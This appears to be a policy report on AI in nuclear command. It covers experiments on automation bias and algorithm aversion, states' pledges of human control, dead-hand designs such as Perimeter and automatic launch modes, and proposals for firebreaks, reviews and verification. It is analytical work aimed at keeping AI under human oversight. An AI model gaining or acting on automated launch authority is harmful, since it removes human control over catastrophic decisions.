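The experiment also covers only the target's side of the crisis, so it can't show whether Putin or any other leader would dare to give up control to make a threat. As Payne points out in *AI Arms and Influence*, such surveys measure what people think about AI in nuclear matters, not how an AI system would behave.

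### Advice about an aeroplane

Keeping a person between the warning and the launch protects against a false alarm only if that person can disagree with the machine. Psychologists describe two errors people make when judging a machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output despite contrary evidence, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give an example of algorithm aversion. In 1988, they write, the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the result and shot the aircraft down.

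To study both errors, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, the same task:

1. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then practised five times with feedback.
2. In each of ten test rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
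3. In most rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong. The text said that it came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and that this adviser had either been through extensive testing or was still being tested.
4. They could keep their answer or change it.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% probability of changing their answer, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. A head of government who uses chatbots but has never studied how a warning system works might well belong to that group.

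But changing an answer can be reasonable. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as well tested. The rate of switching measures how much people relied on advice, but not whether they had good reason to.

### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues made that separation when they repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

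When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in about 8% of rounds and the civilians in about 18%, after adjusting for sex, age, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The margins of error are 4% to 12% for the cadets and 15% to 21% for the civilians, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, while whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

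Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, and ChatGPT was released in between. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The adjustment should account for some of these differences, but it doesn't include nationality.

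The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups, which would mean that training did not reduce it. That figure is doubtful because of how the rounds seem to have been counted. According to the paper, it covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals, 1,592 rounds for civilians and 516 for cadets, are almost exactly what one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice. If they include rounds in which the AI agreed, then a participant who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI confirmed it would count as averse to algorithms. The same problem would make the 8% and 18% figures too low, because a participant who had already made the AI's mistake could not switch to it.

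### Minutes to decide

Accepting 8% of a machine's errors is a good result when spotting aeroplanes, but it would be dangerous in nuclear warning. In the 18 months from January 1979, four American false alarms each led to a threat assessment conference. A single officer who judged alarms at that rate and accepted 8% of them would have passed on a false attack about once every four and a half years. Several officers judging in turn would do much better if they used different evidence rather than all relying on the same screen.

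The advice in these experiments was wrong about half the time, whereas a nuclear warning officer with a good system would see it be right about nearly every launch for years. According to a review of earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If so, improving the system would make false alarms rarer, but the officer would be less likely to catch the ones that remained. He would also know that the system had been extensively tested, and cadets were more willing to defer to a system described that way.

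The experiments do not test the opposite failure, in which a machine gives no warning of a real attack and its operator does nothing. Participants always gave their own answer before receiving any advice, so they could never miss something because the machine did not flag it. Answering first may also have made them more independent of the machine's advice, whereas a president hears the warning before forming a view.

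No published experiment appears to have tested presidents, their advisers or nuclear warning crews in this way. The harder rounds, in which the picture completely hid one of the three identifying features, may be the closest match to a president's situation. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their analysis of errors because participants had no way to check the advice. A president with seven minutes to decide can't look at the missiles himself, and if his officers have all read the same output, asking them adds little. Winnefeld's delayed response would give him an independent check, because within half an hour he would know whether anything had exploded.

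## What nuclear-armed states have promised and what they are building

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises are about the decision to launch. Fewer cover the warnings and advice that a leader would rely on when deciding. The American military is starting to use learned models for such warnings and advice.

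### What each state has said

The table gives a central statement from each of the seven, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | Occasion | Wording | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |
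| France | Joint paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Only through the 2022 joint paper and a 2024 summit text |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations on military AI | Support for "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Only through the 2024 summit text |
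| Russia | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No |

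The American and French promises are the widest because they include the word "informing". Britain, France and the United States used it in a joint 2022 working paper for the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Read literally, their promise covers a satellite crew judging a heat signature as well as a general who briefs the president. But it requires only "human control and involvement", and an officer who passes on a model's conclusion without checking it is still involved. Shanahan points out that the paper presents the promise as long-standing policy and never mentions AI.

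Governments have since used the wording inconsistently. The State Department put it in the draft of a 2023 declaration on responsible military use of AI, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The wording returned in the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in South Korea. Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States endorsed the blueprint.

The American promise has changed too. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 report drops "all actions critical to" and adds "in all cases". The new wording could be a stronger promise, or it could mean that one person somewhere in the process is enough. The report keeps the word "informing".

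Britain promises political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for such use. Russia calls its approach an "immutable constant", but in 2024 it objected to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define the phrase. The objection suits a state that wants few limits, but it is correct. Pakistan supports the phrase without defining it.

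The Chinese promise dates from a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Peru. Vaddi, who worked on it at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that people in nuclear policy wondered why they should take up AI when they had so many other problems. He and McGuire see the statement as only a starting point. A Chinese white paper from November 2025 added that people should take "ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems should stay under human control.

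### Whether the pledges rule out a dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 design satisfies all of these promises in its manual mode, because a president makes the final choice. In automatic mode, the president chooses the responses in peacetime and switches the system on during a crisis, and the machine decides whether an attack has begun. A government could argue that a person had made "the decision to use nuclear weapons" months earlier, and the Biden–Xi statement doesn't clearly exclude that reading.

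Russia could make a similar argument for Perimeter, describing human judgement as decisive because the country's leaders would activate the system and, in most accounts, officers in a bunker would carry out the last steps. Perimeter is harder to reconcile with the 2022 joint paper, because recognising an attack is plainly an action critical to informing a nuclear decision, and in automatic mode no person takes part in it.

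American law is narrower than American policy. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Automatic mode seems to violate this, since nobody acts between the sensor reading and the launch. But the requirement covers only how a decision is carried out, so a president could order a strike based on a faulty model's output without violating it. The section is also a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition with penalties.

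In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in Congress that would go further. One is called the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, and the other is the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, writes that they aim to preserve human accountability and judgement and protect human skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither had passed by late November.

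### Why states that made the promise voted against it

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. According to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

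The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) asks for more than most of the pledges do. It demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this control into practice, and to tell other governments about them as far as national security allows. It also calls nuclear disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war. A government could therefore vote against the resolution and still intend to keep a person in charge of launches.

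Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The American delegation explained this vote more fully than the one on nuclear command, saying the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. That objection to international rules doesn't necessarily explain the vote on nuclear command.

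For Israel and North Korea, there is little besides these votes, and the Arms Control Association lists no pledge from either. Israel doesn't officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so a public promise about controlling them would be awkward. North Korea has come closer than any other government to announcing a dead hand. In 2022 it adopted a law under which it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system. The law doesn't mention AI, and officers with standing orders could carry it out, as American officers would have done under the Furtherance orders.

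The 2025 resolution put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for the following year. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that in October 2026 India told the Assembly's disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. India had said something similar in February. The larger vote that autumn was on a different resolution, about autonomous weapons in general, which 163 states supported according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

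Other meetings have made little progress. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026 as the first gathering on military AI under UN auspices. The 2026 NPT conference ended without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Around the start of December, 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals fully under human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

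### What Trump and Xi agreed

When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes a promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" from the American government's summary and a statement that "AI must be kept under human control" from the Chinese government's. The dialogue could cover nuclear command, but neither passage mentions it or requires the two governments to discuss it.

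Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Reasonably read, the agreement would rule out a fully automatic nuclear launch, because a nuclear strike is a major military action. It would allow a model to advise the president, because a person would still be involved.

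The agreement is less firm than Bessent made it sound. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together so that AI "remains under human control", but didn't mention military decisions. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

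### What the United States is building

The best-documented work is in early warning, where engineers have real launches to learn from. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two projects. In 2024 Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. This would be harder to check than Northrop Grumman's narrow task, which can easily be tested against past launches, because a connection that no analyst has noticed may be an important discovery or a coincidence.

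Neither project shows that a learned model now decides what a warning crew sees. One was in development and the other was a plan.

Testimony from Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, goes further but is less specific. In March 2025 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told senators that the command "will use" AI to speed up decisions, and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. A year later his successor, Richard Correll, told the House of Representatives that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it interpret large amounts of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) cites this as evidence of rapid integration.

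Correll's statement is good evidence that his staff use AI, but it doesn't show whether they use it to assess a missile warning, plan strikes or sort maintenance records. He also linked this use to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce, which gave him a reason to emphasise his command's progress. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, give a more restrained assessment in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). They think nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They add that work on nuclear systems continues, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3.

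Software that defends NC3 networks can affect a launch decision, even though it seems the safest of these uses because it never judges whether missiles are coming. Suppose a program detects unusual traffic from a radar station and cuts the connection to contain a possible intruder. If the traffic was unusual because the radar had picked up an attack, the crew would lose the second source of evidence when they most needed it. The designers would have to choose between an automatic cut-off, which works as fast as a cyberattack, and an alert that waits for an engineer.

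The case that AI already shapes nuclear planning and advice relies more on inference. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, Isabelle Williams lists intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support among the uses of AI that are entering the nuclear field. She points out that armed forces already use AI for many of these tasks in Ukraine and Iran. It is reasonable to expect the same tools to reach nuclear planners, because the same intelligence agencies serve nuclear planners and conventional forces. But their use in a conventional war isn't evidence that anyone has used them to choose a nuclear target.

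All of these projects are American. The United States holds public hearings and announces many of its contracts, while Russia, China and North Korea reveal far less. The shortage of published projects in those countries is therefore weak evidence that they have none.

### How far limits should go

Some proposals deal only with the launch. In 2021 a US national commission on AI recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp also argued for such statements, and they call China's agreement in 2024 a valuable first step. Such a promise is achievable because no government has announced that it wants a machine to authorise launches, so governments would give up little by making it now. It might also restrain a leader who later came to fear for his second-strike forces.

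The weakness of a promise to keep humans in control is that it prevents the mistake people are least likely to make deliberately, which is giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls automated launch authority well understood and relatively easy to forbid. He is more worried about models outside the nuclear system whose mistakes reach a president's briefing unnoticed. A president who believed that briefing could start a war without breaking any promise about human control.

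Kimball, who heads the pro-disarmament Arms Control Association, therefore wants limits on AI in warning and advice as well. He proposes "firebreaks" that would stop an automated process until a person approves the next step. AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. Planners would not use AI to select targets for nuclear war plans, or to choose new ones during a nuclear war. Otherwise, he argues, leaders with very little time might receive a list of strikes devised by an algorithm and trust it too readily.

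The ban on targeting would improve a president's information more than the physical gap would. A physical gap between a warning system and the missiles prevents a launch that nobody ordered, but it doesn't stop a false warning from reaching the president. In 1979 and 1980, the faulty computers had no automatic link to the weapons, and the danger was that people would believe the display. Kimball also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Like Winnefeld's delayed response, this would leave time to discover the error.

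Shanahan would ban less in advance. He wants studies of how AI anywhere in the armed forces could influence a nuclear decision, and bans where those studies find the combined risk too high. He also wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. During a crisis, disclosure alone might do little to help a president who has seven minutes to decide. It would help more before a crisis, because officers who know that two of their sources depend on the same model can arrange for a third that doesn't.

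Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, sees more to gain from AI in warning systems. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also detect odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument, since equipment faults caused several past false alarms. She would keep people responsible for deciding whether a launch is a threat, because that depends on political and military context the software may lack.

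The earlier invented figures show both the benefit and the limit of her proposal. In that example, a sensor raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 hours and an attack occurs in 1 of every 10 million. If better software made false alarms ten times rarer without missing more attacks, crews would face about 100 of them in ten million hours instead of 1,000. But the chance that any given alarm was real would rise only from about 0.1% to about 1%, so crews would need to stay nearly as sceptical as before. They might instead become less sceptical, because people tend to question a machine less when it is almost always right.

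Supporters of limits and supporters of bounded use disagree mainly about which mistakes would remain after AI is introduced. If AI removes ordinary false alarms and adds few new ones, refusing to use it would leave an avoidable danger in place. If it introduces rare but convincing errors that affect several sensors at once, fewer alarms could hide a greater risk of war. Tests on ordinary launches can't settle this, because they don't show how the software would perform in an attack by an enemy who has studied it.

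Agahi uses an example from conventional war to warn against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The United States used AI to help find targets in Iran in 2026, and a strike on 28 February hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people. An officer who takes the time can check a school's location against a recent photograph, but he has much less opportunity to check anything when a missile is incoming.

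### Reviews that a state can do alone

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, recommends fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. These regular, independent reviews examine how a country's nuclear systems could cause accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Williams argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. She also observes that the people who build the most advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. A review would have to include both groups.

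A government can start such a review without waiting for its rivals, and its reviewers can see secrets that foreign inspectors could not. They could trace each item on a president's warning display back to its source and identify every machine-learning model along the way. Only people with this access could properly investigate Reiner and Wehsener's concern that two supposedly separate warning channels might share a weakness.

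Reviews have drawbacks too. A software update can make the findings obsolete, so a review every ten years would suit a missile silo better than a learned model. Sagan's work on nuclear accidents suggests that the armed forces might also resist findings that embarrassed them. Because most of the findings would be secret, a US review would do little to reassure China.

In November 2026, *Arms Control Today* published two features on the gap between the principle of human control and practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need cooperative security agreements to turn this broad principle into working safeguards. The other feature covers how to reduce the risks of integrating AI into nuclear weapons operations.

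### How anyone could check

Arms control has usually dealt with things that people can count during inspections or in satellite images. Kimball proposes a freeze on strategic launchers, of which Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 and China has an estimated 550, including empty silos. Each side could largely verify such a freeze by satellite. But satellite images can't show whether the software in a command bunker needs a person's approval to launch, and an engineer could change that software after an inspector left.

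Even with full access, an inspector might confirm that the system stops until an officer presses a key, but not that the officer would think before pressing it. Pledges about information have a more basic problem. The Arms Control Association notes that states have agreed on no definitions or guidelines for how AI may be used in nuclear operations. Nobody can detect a violation of these pledges until states agree on what would count as one.

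One reply is to build the safeguard into hardware, which is easier to examine than code. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* (2026), a Russian news article that cites unnamed experts, lists several such measures. A "data diode" lets information travel in only one direction, so a warning computer could send data to a command post but receive nothing back. Mechanical locks that need two people with separate keys would stop software from completing a launch alone. Inspectors could examine a lock or a diode without seeing any secret code, but they would still have to enter some of the country's most secret buildings, and they couldn't rule out a second launch system elsewhere.

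Another reply is to accept that strict verification is impossible and pursue more modest measures. *War on the Rocks* compares the US–China dialogue to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made each side less opaque to the other. The incident channel can't be enforced and wouldn't restrain either country's AI, but it could still let one government tell the other that strange activity by its own forces came from a software fault. That would be valuable because, as Shanahan warns, even the belief that a rival is automating its nuclear command could be destabilising. However, the channel depends on each side believing the other, and an attacker might also blame a software fault.

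How much verification a promise needs also depends on what a state could gain by secretly breaking it. Hidden missiles make a country stronger whether or not its enemies know about them. A hidden dead hand, like Perimeter, can reassure only its owners, and it exposes them to an accidental war. The temptation to cheat on a ban on letting AI launch weapons is therefore fairly small, so the ban might survive with little checking. But a state that secretly used AI for faster warning would get the full benefit. Governments that believe this benefit is large are unlikely to give it up just because a rival promises to do the same. If they come to believe that the models are unreliable, they will have their own reasons to limit them.

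Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of experts from many countries on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they do about the risks. The reports could be incomplete or false, but each government would at least have to write down what it means by human control, and other governments could question the differences. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle of human control into practice. By November, according to Pravda.Ru, the association was reporting that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT were holding closed consultations on strategic stability and the risks of AI.
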